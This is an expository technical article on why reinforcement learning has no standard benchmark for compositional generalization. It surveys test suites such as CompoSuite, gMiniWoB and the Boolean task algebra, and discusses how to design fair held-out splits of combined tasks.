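# Benchmarks for compositional generalization in reinforcement learning: why none is standard and what a fair one would require

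## What compositional generalization is, and what is missing

Compositional generalization is the ability to solve a new task that combines familiar parts in a new way. Researchers test for it by withholding some combinations during training and then measuring how often the system succeeds on them. The ability matters most in fields such as robotics, where there are far more possible tasks than anyone can train a system on. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers have proposed several test suites for it since 2021, but none has become standard. Most papers use their own tasks, so readers usually cannot tell from the published numbers which of two methods generalizes better.

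### Learning from reward

An agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state, for instance the position of every joint of a robot arm and of every object on the table. The agent chooses an action, such as a small movement of the hand, the environment passes into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this arrangement, a Markov decision process, as a tuple:

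$$M = (S, A, R, T, p)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for a step, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $p(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is now usually a neural network. Learning means adjusting the policy to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an attempt.

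For a long time, most RL researchers measured an agent's return in the same environment it had trained in, so an agent could score high by memorizing. Kirk and colleagues name the Atari games and the physics simulator MuJoCo as benchmarks of this kind. Policies trained this way did badly when the environment changed even slightly, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting situation was new.

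### New combinations of old parts

Suppose that an agent can control either of two robot arms, and that the object on the table is either a box or a plate. The agent learns to lift the box with arm A and the plate with arm B. Then it has to lift the plate with arm A:

| | Box | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm A** | training | test |
| **Arm B** | not used | training |

The agent has practised with arm A and with plates, but never with both together. If it succeeds with the pair, it has generalized compositionally, and if it does so without further training on that pair, it has done so zero-shot. The test requires familiar parts in a new combination. Failure with a third arm would be no evidence about composition because a part would be new, and success would be no evidence if the agent had already practised with arm A and the plate together.

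Compositional generalization is attractive because a few components, meaning the reusable parts of a task, can be combined into many tasks. Ten robot arms, ten objects and ten obstacles, for example, are thirty components that make a thousand tasks. An agent that could recombine what it knows might learn from a few dozen of those tasks and solve the rest.

Nothing guarantees that it can, because arm A's gripper might open wide enough for the edge of the box and still be the wrong shape for a plate, and neither training task would reveal this. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Relational Structural Causal Models*. For any model of how objects affect one another, and any set of combinations already seen, there is a second model that matches the first on everything seen but differs on an unseen combination. In their example, one rule is that a car brakes if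 any signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians, and another is that it brakes if an odd number of them do. The two rules are indistinguishable as long as no car has more than one signal. When a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing, the chance that it brakes is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. The theorem is about predicting what happens in a scene, not about policies learned from reward, but the lesson probably carries over. That would mean an agent can pass such a test only if the parts combine in a regular way and something in its design or instructions leads it to expect that regularity.

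The term also has wider senses. Kirk and colleagues borrow five from *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a study of neural networks for language, and illustrate three with toy blocks. Systematicity is the ability to stack known blocks in new configurations, and the arm-and-plate test is also a test of systematicity. Productivity is the ability to cope with more blocks than in training. Substitutivity is the ability to cope with blocks of a new color, when color makes no difference to the physics. Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish (2023), in *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications*, also count a change in the number of objects as compositional generalization in RL. Two papers that report results on "compositional generalization" may therefore have measured different abilities.

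### Families of tasks, and what makes a benchmark

A single Markov decision process describes a single task. For a family of tasks, Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a parameter $c$, the context. The context fixes which task the agent faces. It stays the same throughout an attempt and may change the reward, the physics, the starting situation and what the agent observes, while the set of actions stays fixed. In the example the context is a pair, $c = (\text{arm}, \text{object})$. The designer picks a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$, and scores the policy by its average return on the second set:

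$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{test}}}\left[\text{return of } \pi \text{ in task } c\right]$$

The definition of compositional generalization then requires every test context to be absent from $C_{\text{train}}$, but each of its coordinates to appear there in another context. The same approach works for tasks whose parts occur in sequence. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) represents a task as an ordered list of subtasks, $(l_1, \ldots, l_n)$, and measures how much performance drops from the lists used in training to new lists of the same subtasks.

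Some families of tasks don't allow designers to withhold chosen combinations of factors for testing. Procgen, a well-known set of video games for testing generalization, generates each level from a random seed. Agents are usually trained on 200 seeds and tested on the full range of seeds. A seed doesn't specify a level's factors separately, so designers can't use it to withhold a particular combination. *Beyond Mimicry* (2026) concludes that when an agent fails on a new Procgen level, we can't tell whether it failed to recombine what it knew or met a game mechanic it had never seen. Designers therefore need environments whose factors they can set by hand.

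Kirk and colleagues therefore define a benchmark as an environment, meaning the whole family of tasks, combined with an evaluation protocol. The protocol specifies which contexts are for training and which for testing, how the agent may sample the training contexts, and how much experience it gets. One environment supports many protocols. If one laboratory trains on two of the four arm-and-object pairs and another trains on three in the same simulator, they are using different benchmarks, so success rates of 70% in the first and 80% in the second would not show whose method is better. Kirk and colleagues' table lists 55 environments that researchers could use to test some kind of zero-shot generalization, so the field does not lack environments.

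### The precedent from language

Language research got shared tests of this ability some years earlier. It usually used supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples paired with the right answers, so a test could be little more than a file with one list of examples for training and another for testing. Lake and Baroni (2018) released such a dataset, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It pairs short commands with sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. SCAN was useful because of how it split the commands into training and test sets. One split is random. In another, the system learns "run", "run twice" and plain "jump", and is then tested on "jump twice".

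*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) later tested six kinds of model on these SCAN splits. An LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, got 99.9% right on the random split and 0.4% on the "jump" split. T5, a model pretrained on large amounts of text, got 95.0% on the "jump" split, but its pretraining text had already included the verb "jump".

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced the intuition behind such splits with a measurement. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds, and they ask for two things: the atoms should be about equally frequent in training and test, and the compounds should differ as much as possible. For both they compute a divergence,

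$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of item $k$ in the training and test data. $D$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms $\alpha$ is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, since it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than exactly how often.

In the arm-and-object table, testing only arm A with the plate gives a compound divergence of 1, as it should be, but an atom divergence of about 0.29, because arm B and the box never appear in the test. Keysers and colleagues allow an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Adding the unused fourth pair, arm B with the box, to the test lowers it to zero.

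They used this method to build CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. A system might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Their hardest splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with zero for a random split. All three network types they tried did badly on those splits, and accuracy fell as the divergence rose. They also made new splits of SCAN this way. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on learned simulators for planning, still cites both datasets as the early benchmarks that exposed the failure.

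A common dataset makes two results comparable, but it may not measure compositional generalization in general, and in language the existing datasets so far don't seem to. Sun and colleagues tested whether the language datasets rank models in the same order. They compared 18 splits of four datasets, including SCAN, by the rank correlation between the models' scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over pairs of splits was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs passed 0.7, their threshold for high agreement. Six models make for a coarse ranking, and even repeated runs on the same split agreed only to 0.76, but the gap between 0.76 and 0.22 is too wide for these limitations to explain.

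### The complaint

RL has not yet reached that second problem. In *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, Mendez and Eaton (2022) observe that the popular RL benchmarks present each task in isolation, so work on many tasks, whether learned together (multitask) or one after another (lifelong), has "resorted to ad hoc evaluation settings, slowing down progress". That complaint covers much more than composition. Their second, narrower complaint is that although suites with many tasks had begun to appear, it remained unclear what an agent could carry over from one task to another. Researchers could therefore compare scores on these suites fairly and still not learn whether an agent had found the parts that the tasks share. Mendez and Eaton name SCAN, CFQ and two other datasets as exceptions, all from supervised learning. For RL they mention two "initial steps": CompoSuite,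 a set of robot-arm tasks that they built with two colleagues, and a 2021 benchmark by Gur and colleagues for subtasks carried out in sequence.

Two years later, Bakirtzis, Savvas and colleagues (2024) published *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, a paper on the mathematics of composing tasks. In its limitations section, they write that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark for compositional generalization and needs standard metrics. As a result, they say, comparisons between algorithms "rely on inconsistent criteria or non-comparable tasks".

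Bakirtzis and colleagues support their claim that a comprehensive benchmark is missing by citing CompoSuite and the benchmark by Gur and colleagues, both of which were proposed to fill that gap. The claim is still partly defensible because each benchmark covers only one of the two ways of combining parts. Yet Bakirtzis and colleagues used neither for their own experiments, which run on four tasks from a general robot simulator. We therefore need to explain why no existing suite is shared, even among researchers who cite these suites and regret the lack of a standard.

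### Whether it still holds

Recent papers repeat the complaint, though often about a neighboring topic. *Position* (2026), which argues that RL agents should keep learning after deployment, calls the lack of benchmarks one of the main barriers to research on continual RL, the lifelong half of Mendez and Eaton's subject. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds "modified RL benchmarks or ad-hoc metrics" in causal RL. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that without a common protocol it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the model or from the data, the reward or the details of the code. Surveys of young fields tend to include such statements, so they are weak evidence on their own, and the tests researchers actually use are better evidence.

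Two RL papers from early 2025 use quite different tests. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) randomly splits its own tasks in half, trains the agent on one half and tests it on the other. This resembles SCAN's random split, which networks passed easily. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025) uses part of OGBench, a suite for learning from recorded data, in which the agent sees only short pieces of a longer task and has to join them up. The two papers' results can't be compared. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still cites CompoSuite, but as one specialized benchmark in a list that also includes several video games. In language, by contrast, Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, could train models with RL and evaluate them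 on several compositional benchmarks.

The complaint is liveliest in robotics, among researchers who train policies by imitation learning, that is, by copying recorded demonstrations. There the typical response to the lack of a standard is a new suite. Between June and November 2026 at least five papers built one:

- *ATOM-Bench* (2026) moved the test onto physical robots.
- *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) objected that earlier compositional suites train on all their tasks at once and never in sequence.
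- *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) constructed two benchmarks of its own inside LIBERO, an existing suite of tabletop tasks.
- Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, found that neither LIBERO nor the similar suite CALVIN separates training on single skills from testing on unseen sequences of them.
- Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, compared 17 earlier suites with their own.

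Wilcox and colleagues say a useful suite should vary one kind of novelty at a time, run on a university's budget, and use tasks similar to those current robot models have trained on. They say no existing simulated benchmark met all three conditions. LIBERO is still often used, but it no longer separates the best models, which succeed in more than 98% of attempts. Compositional generalization is still far from solved. The strongest model on the single-arm half of Wilcox and colleagues' new suite was π0.5, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model. It succeeded in 62.8% of attempts at tasks it had trained on and 46.7% of attempts at new compositions of familiar subtasks.

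An RL researcher could borrow the test tasks of such a suite, but not its training protocol, which is a fixed set of 7,000 demonstrations. An agent that learns from reward instead needs a reward function and a set amount of practice.

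## What is being combined

In the arm-and-plate example, the parts were an arm and an object, and both affect every movement the robot makes. Other researchers test composition by having an agent open a drawer and then pick up a cup, after it has done each only separately. Still others teach the agent to find the left rooms and the top rooms, then give it a goal such as "reach a room that is on the left but not at the top". These problems are hard for different reasons, so an agent's score on one does little to predict its score on the others.

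### Parts that act at the same moment

In functional composition, several components shape every action. Suppose arm A has to lift a plate over a low wall. The arm's reach, the plate's width and the wall's height together determine where each joint can go at each moment, so the agent can't deal with the arm first and the wall later. CompoSuite tests this kind of composition, which is difficult because the components interfere with each other. Even if arm A has lifted a box over the wall and a plate from an empty table, lifting the plate over the wall may require a movement it has never made.

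New combinations of features usually require less new behavior. In the gridworld BabyAI, which *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example of hand-built rewards, an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". A designer could train it on red keys and blue balls, then test it on a red ball. The agent walks to a red ball just as it walks to a blue one, so this would mostly test recognition. An agent could pass this test and still be unable to get the plate over the wall, and a skilled controller with poor vision could move the plate but fail this test.

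Changing the number of objects also raises the problem of how their effects add up, as with the car that has two signals instead of one. Ejaz and Bareinboim show that a model can sometimes make justified predictions about such cases if it starts with assumptions about which kinds of object influence which. In simulated traffic scenes with varying numbers of cars, signals and pedestrians, a model with these assumptions built in outperformed models that ignore relations between objects.

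### Subtasks in sequence

In temporal composition, the agent carries out subtasks one after another. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) released two environments for it. One of them, Compositional MiniGrid, is a gridworld with six subtasks: pick up a key, unlock a door, pick up a ball, open a box, drop the ball in the box and reach the goal. Some subtasks depend on others. For example, the agent can't unlock a door without the key.

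The second environment, gMiniWoB, generates websites. Each page is a subtask that the agent must complete before moving to the next. Pages are built from 40 primitives, which are common web elements such as navigation bars, dropdown menus, text boxes and shopping carts. Of these, 26 are active, meaning each adds something to the agent's instructions. A "First Name" box, for example, adds a first name to enter. The other 14 are passive, like an advertising banner, and the agent has to ignore them or use them only to navigate. Gur and colleagues estimate that websites of up to 10 pages allow about 10^14 possible tasks.

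The agent sees the current page as a tree of elements, along with a list of fields, such as a departure date of "Friday" and a destination of "Los Angeles (LAX)". For each action, it picks an element on the page and a field whose value it types there. The test sites are a login page, an address form, a payment form, a flight booking and a shop, each at four levels of difficulty. The sites range from 5 fields for the login to 12 for the shop.

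Long chains are hard even when nothing about them is new. Gur and colleagues show that the chance of reaching the end of a chain by random moves falls exponentially with its length. If an agent had a one-in-two chance of completing each link, it would complete ten links about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that fails a long test task may therefore have failed to learn the long training tasks too, which is a different problem from being unable to recombine what it knows.

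Their method, CoDE, addresses this with a second network that builds the training sites. This network earns more reward for adding primitives when the best agent succeeds and loses reward for adding them when all the agents fail, so the sites grow as the agents improve. These agents succeeded in 92% to 98% of attempts on the five test sites, while the two other methods that trained a single agent for all five never got above 23%. In Compositional MiniGrid, CoDE solved 45% of tasks and the baseline 16%. CoDE therefore scored about twice as high on one temporal suite as on the other, although the same researchers built both.

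One likely reason is that filling in forms repeats a single skill. The agent compares each element with each field and types the best match, so a form with 12 fields mostly requires repeating that comparison more times. The skills needed to use a key, a door and a ball overlap less.

The number of possible tasks isn't a good guide to what a suite tests either. In another experiment, Gur and colleagues replaced the 40 primitives with 3,500 from 200 real websites, which raised the number of possible tasks to about 10^31. Success on the test tasks ranged from 63% on a login page to 9% on the hardest payment form. Most of the collected primitives were username, password and address fields, so the agents had practised some parts far more than others.

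Suites of this kind usually report an average over test tasks. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the agent's performance on the worst task. Its main example is a small racing car that has to drive any track made of five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. There are almost ten million sequences of ten segments. If the car has a separate policy for each kind of segment, each trained only to reach the end of its segment, it may finish a right turn close to a wall and pointing at it. The car has completed the subtask, but the next policy has almost no chance of succeeding from this handoff state, the state in which it takes over.

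They therefore look for the set of policies $\Pi$, one for each kind of segment, that maximizes

$$J(\Pi) = \inf_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{return of } \Pi \text{ on the sequence } \tau\right]$$

where $\inf_\tau$ stands for the least favorable sequence of segments. They treat the search as a game against an adversary who picks the next segment each time the car finishes one. The value of finishing in a given position is then the value of starting the worst possible next segment from there. The algorithm trains each segment's policy with this value as its final reward, recomputes the values from the new policies and repeats. In worlds with finitely many states, the values converge to the solution of the game. The car learns to leave each segment facing straight along the next one.

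The adversary in this game is stronger than any real track, because it can see where the car ended up before choosing. The score in the game is therefore a lower bound on the score for the worst track. Policies trained this way outperformed the baselines on the car and in a second environment, where a robot has to visit any given sequence of rooms. Two agents can easily rank differently on average and worst-case scores, since an agent that crashes on one rare sequence of turns may still have the better average. A temporal benchmark has to specify which of these scores it measures.

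Researchers don't use the labels for these kinds of composition consistently. Bakirtzis and colleagues describe their approach as a shift from temporal to functional composition, but their robot reaches for an object, lifts it and puts it down, a sequence most others would call temporal composition.

### Goals built with logic

In logical composition, the parts are goals, and a new task joins them with operators such as "and", "or" and "not". *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) uses a gridworld with four rooms and a possible goal at the center of each. The agent trains on two tasks, "reach one of the top rooms" and "reach one of the left rooms". Each set of rooms defines a task, so there are 16 tasks, and logical operators can build all of them from those two.

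An agent in RL often learns a value function, which gives the return it can expect from each state. Combining the ordinary value functions of the two tasks fails because each describes only the way to the nearest goal. Suppose the agent stands in the bottom right room and has to satisfy "top and left". Its nearest goal is the top right room for the "top" task and the bottom left room for the "left" task, so neither function contains information about the top left room, the only one that satisfies both.

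Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn an extended value function, $\bar{Q}(s,g,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent means to finish at goal $g$. Finishing at a different goal brings a large penalty during training, so the agent learns how to reach every goal, including those that the current task doesn't want. The operators then become simple arithmetic:

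$$\bar{Q}_{1 \text{ and } 2} = \min(\bar{Q}_1, \bar{Q}_2), \qquad \bar{Q}_{1 \text{ or } 2} = \max(\bar{Q}_1, \bar{Q}_2)$$

For "not", the agent adds the values for the task that wants every goal and the task that wants none, and subtracts the values for the task it is negating. Suppose that each step costs 0.1, that finishing in a wanted room earns 2 and that finishing in an unwanted one costs 0.1. From the bottom right room, the values are:

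| Finish in | Steps | "Top" | "Left" | "Top and left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Bottom left | 5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Bottom right | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The last column holds the smaller of the two values before it. Its highest entry is for the top left room, so the agent goes there without further training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method on a video game in which the agent sees only the image and collects colored shapes. The agent learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, objects that were blue, square or both, and objects that were blue or square but not both.

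Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that an agent needs only two value functions when all tasks share the same world, differ only in the rewards at the goals, and have deterministic actions. Each goal is either desired or not in a given task, so the agent learns one value function for the task where every goal is desired and one for the task where none is. To solve a new task, it works out which goals are desired and looks up the values. In a version with 16 rooms, two value functions cover all 65,536 possible tasks, and in the paper's experiments, learning more base tasks did not lead to better final policies.

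This is a strength of the method, but it makes such a suite a weak test of generalization. Once the agent can reach each goal separately, it only has to apply set operations that the designers have supplied, so the huge number of composed tasks adds almost no difficulty.

The problem is harder when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an agent can walk to either of two rooms in ten steps, or take a slide that drops it in one of them at random in a single step. If the task is "reach either room", the slide earns 1.9 and walking earns 1.0. But when only one room is the goal, the slide risks a large penalty for reaching the wrong one. Both rooms' value functions therefore rate the slide below walking, and the composed agent walks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every possible set of wanted goals needs a different best action, so no small collection of learned values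 is enough. When they made the agent slip in random directions, composed policies stayed close to the optimum at low slip rates and fell further behind as the rate rose. If the environments in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' earlier experiments were only mildly random, this fits their finding that breaking the assumptions did little harm.

Boolean operators have no notion of order. Linear temporal logic adds one, with operators such as F ("eventually"), G ("always") and "until". "Fetch coffee, take it to the office and never step on the decorations" becomes

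$$F(\text{coffee} \land F\,\text{office}) \land G\,\lnot\text{decoration}$$

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent such a formula as its instruction. The agent is trained on some formulas and tested on others, in gridworlds and in continuous control, with sets of up to about 10^39 different tasks. With that many tasks, almost any test formula will be new as a whole, but a particular pairing of subgoals within it may not be new unless the designer deliberately withholds that pairing from training. Li and colleagues describe DeepLTL, a later method by Jackermeier and Abate, as one of several that train reusable skills for a planner to use.

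Li and colleagues withheld combinations of boxes from the agent's initial data. Their simulated robot environment, DrawerWorld, has two drawers and three boxes, but the agent starts from recorded attempts in which the robot never touches more than one box. One test task is to pick up the red box, then the blue one, then the green one. They write tasks as reward machines, which are diagrams of states and arrows that track which subgoals the agent has completed and when it earns a reward. From the recordings, the agent learns to recognize basic facts, such as whether it is holding the red box, and to estimate how close it is to making each one true or false. It combines these estimates by taking minimums and maximums, as in the Boolean task algebra. The agent learned to pick up all three boxes, while three methods that learned from whole tasks or instructions scored zero on every DrawerWorld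 task.

But the agent still has to train a new policy for each new task by trial and error, using rewards that it works out from the formula, so this isn't zero-shot generalization. Only its ability to judge success carries over to the new combination. That also explains why Li and colleagues can use ordinary value functions despite the problem with the nearest goal. With a red circle on one side and a blue triangle on the other, their agent will overestimate how close it is to a red triangle. However, it uses the estimate only as a hint during training, so it can still find out that the estimate was wrong.

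### Five tests for one agent

The five forms in *Compositionality decomposed* divide the field differently, by what an agent does with the parts. Kirk and colleagues illustrated only the first three with blocks, but the other two can be applied to a block-stacking agent as well:

| Form | Training | Test | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Red on blue, green on yellow | Red on yellow | The tower stands |
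| Productivity | Towers of up to three blocks | Towers of five | The tower stands |
| Substitutivity | Towers of plain blocks, and a striped block that the agent only lifts on its own | A tower with the striped block in place of a plain one | The agent builds it as before |
| Localism | Towers of three, built from the ground | A third block on a tower of two that is already there | The agent places the block in the same way |
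| Overgeneralization | Blocks that balance when centered, and one lopsided block that doesn't | The lopsided block, while training is still going on | The agent centers it at first, and is wrong |

The row on substitutivity does not follow Kirk and colleagues, whose blocks of a new color would introduce a part that the agent has never encountered. *Compositionality decomposed* avoids this by including the substitute in the training data. In one version the substitute appears as often as the original and in similar places, while in a harder version it appears only in very short examples. The striped block, which the agent has only lifted, is like the harder version.

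Overgeneralization doesn't fit into an ordinary benchmark. The evidence for it is a mistake during training, like a child saying "goed" instead of "went", which suggests that the learner has picked up a rule and is applying it too widely. A score based on average return would count that mistake against the agent.

Localism concerns whether an agent treats a finished part as a unit. In arithmetic it should, because 14 − (2 + 3) equals 14 − 5 no matter how the 5 was reached. *Compositionality decomposed* tests this by comparing a model's answer to a whole expression with its answer when it has to work out the parts first. With real blocks, treating the tower as a unit can be a mistake. If the agent's own tower leans a little to the left, the third block should go a little to the right, and an agent that places it as usual will knock the tower over.

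None of the RL papers above tested one agent on all of these kinds and forms. So RL has no counterpart to the rank correlations that Sun and colleagues computed for language datasets, and the case for keeping the scores separate rests on what the tasks require.

### When solved parts give a solved whole

An agent can solve each part of a task and still fail at the whole. *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2022) gives conditions under which this can't happen. It uses category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. Here the objects are Markov decision processes. A map sends the states and actions of one process to those of another so that the transition probabilities and rewards agree. If the map never merges two states or two actions, the first process is a subprocess of the second.

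Their central operation, gluing, joins two processes, $M_1$ and $M_2$, that both contain a third, $M_3$. The glued process, written $M_1 \cup_{M_3} M_2$, treats the two copies of $M_3$ as one and leaves everything else unchanged. In their example, a robot arm fetches an object from a box and puts it on a shelf outside. While the object lies in the box, a state has to record the positions of both the hand and the object. Once the hand holds the object, the two positions coincide, so one is enough. The first process covers the hand and the object in the box, the second covers a hand carrying the object, and the designer glues them along the states in which the hand has just taken hold.

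Bakirtzis and colleagues prove that such a glued process always exists, so we can always join the worlds. Joining the policies is harder. Suppose an agent has an optimal policy for each subtask and switches to the next policy whenever it completes a subtask. Its behavior is optimal for the whole chain if two conditions hold. The first is that the agent can't undo a completed subtask, which a designer can ensure by removing the actions that would undo it, such as letting go of the object inside the box. The second is monotonicity, which means roughly that the best action for the current subtask is still the best when the later subtasks count as well.

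In the 2024 paper, Bakirtzis and colleagues call monotonicity a strong assumption and mention a case that violates it, in which an agent on a grid has to come within a certain distance of two places equally far from its start. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent starts at (0, 0) and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Target A is at (−4, 3) and target B is at (4, 3), so both are 5 units away in a straight line. The agent has to come within 4 units of A and then within 4 units of B, in as few steps as possible.

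| Plan | Steps to get near A | Further steps to get near B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A alone, by way of (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best for A alone, by way of (−2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Best for both, by way of (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The square (0, 3) is exactly 4 units from both targets, so an agent that walks straight up completes both subtasks at once. No optimal policy for A will take it there, because completing A alone takes only two steps. The conflict appears after the first step up, at (0, 1), where the best move for A is left but the best move for the whole task is up. This problem would disappear if the agent had to stand on A itself and then on B, because there would be only one place to finish the first subtask, and the quickest way there would always be part of the quickest way overall. Bakirtzis and colleagues use a task like this, with three single squares to visit in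 order, as an example where their theorem does apply.

The rules of the test determine whether any of this affects the score. An agent that chains its two optimal policies needs four or six steps but visits both targets, so it would get full marks on a benchmark that counts successes. If the same benchmark allowed only three steps, the agent would fail every time, even though it had learned both parts perfectly and combined them correctly.

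This limit differs from the one Ejaz and Bareinboim proved, in which the agent can't know how the parts will interact. The agent in the grid example can still fail even if it knows everything about the world, if it relies on the policies that were best for each part.

Some composed tasks have no solution. Suppose a wall has two gaps, and one obstacle blocks the left gap while another blocks the right. The agent can get past either obstacle alone, but not both together. A program that combines logical formulas at random will eventually produce an impossible goal, such as reaching a room that is both at the top and not at the top. Gur and colleagues constrain their site generator so that it can't build impossible tasks, and other designers would need a similar guarantee.

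Benchmark designers therefore need to know, for each composed task, whether a solution exists and whether an agent could reach it by recombining policies for the parts. They can find out directly by training one reference agent on the composed task and building another by chaining the best available policies for its parts. If only the first succeeds, an agent that fails the test may still have recombined its skills well. Theory can't replace this check. Bakirtzis and colleagues state that their robot tasks satisfy monotonicity, but when they reused a policy for lifting a single block in a task with two blocks, the hand sometimes got stuck on the second block. The policy was a solution for a world with only one block, and that world isn't a part of the two-block task.

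## Which combinations are held out

Once designers know that their composed tasks can be solved, they have to choose which tasks to keep out of training. This choice, called the split, can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In *CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing et al., 2022), the same kind of agent succeeded in 8% of attempts at new tasks under one split and 88% under another.

### New values and new combinations

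A test task can be new because it contains a value that never occurred in training, or because it combines familiar values in a new way. Kirk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulator in which friction and gravity vary. In some training environments, friction lies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity lies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Possible test environments then fall into three groups:

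| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation: the agent trained on settings like this |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation: both values are familiar, but not together |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: friction is outside its training range |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation: both values are outside their ranges |

Only combinatorial interpolation tests compositional generalization as defined here.

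Kirk and colleagues also describe combinatorial interpolation as the part of the training set's convex hull that training left out. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. Here it is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), where friction and gravity always add up to at least 1.5. Both of their examples, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), lie outside it. The definition by separate ranges fits these examples, and it works for robot arms and objects, which have no natural order and so no region between them.

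This training set is hard to generalize from because friction and gravity never depart from 1 at the same time, so the agent has no evidence that they can vary independently. If designers let both vary together in part of the range, the remaining combinations become easier. Kirk and colleagues also rank the kinds of novelty by difficulty. Filling in between ordered values, such as two strengths of gravity, is probably easiest. New combinations of unordered values, such as arms and objects, come next, followed by ordered values beyond the training range. New unordered values, such as an arm not seen in training, are hardest.

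Continuous factors also allow a shortcut. An environment with friction and gravity both at 0.95 is a new combination, but an agent that treats it like (1, 1) would probably do well. A score averaged over the whole region would mix near-copies with real tests of recombination.

### Why a random seed is not enough

Kirk and colleagues point out that in a seed-based game like Procgen, the designer's only real choice is whether to train on one seed, a small set, or all but a few kept for testing. New combinations may still appear by chance, but nobody can tell which levels contain them.

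Suppose, for example, that each level has one of ten enemies and one of ten kinds of terrain, and the generator picks them uniformly and independently. The chance that a particular pair never occurs in 200 training levels is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. About 87% of test levels would contain a pair that the agent has seen in training, and the average score would mostly reflect those levels. To score the other 13% separately, researchers would have to label every level with its enemy and terrain, or take the generator apart. Kirk and colleagues say that either would take significant effort.

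Of the 55 environments in their table, 21 use seeds in this way, though some of these also have factors that researchers can set. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify as much of a gridworld as the experiment requires and let the generator vary the rest, while still knowing which combinations the agent has met.

### CompoSuite's 256 tasks

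CompoSuite works on the same principle. The designer picks four components for each task, and chance decides only details such as where the object starts. The components lie on four axes, with four choices on each:

| Axis | Components |
|---|---|
| Robot arm | KUKA's IIWA, Kinova's Jaco and Gen3, Franka's Panda |
| Object | A box, gripped from above; a hollow box, gripped by one edge; a plate, gripped from the side by its rim; a dumbbell, gripped from the side by its bar |
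| Obstacle | None; a wall in front of the object; a doorway in front of the object; a wall between the object's bin and the goal |
| Objective | Pick the object up and place it in a second bin; push it there; drop it in a trash can; put it on a shelf |

Combining four options for each of four elements gives $4^4 = 256$ tasks. In one task, a Panda arm must get around a wall, pick up a dumbbell and put it on a shelf.

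All four arms have seven joints and the same two-finger gripper, so a policy controls each arm with eight numbers: a target angle for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper. But the arms differ in size, shape and joint limits, so the same angles put the gripper in different places, and a policy for one arm doesn't work on another.

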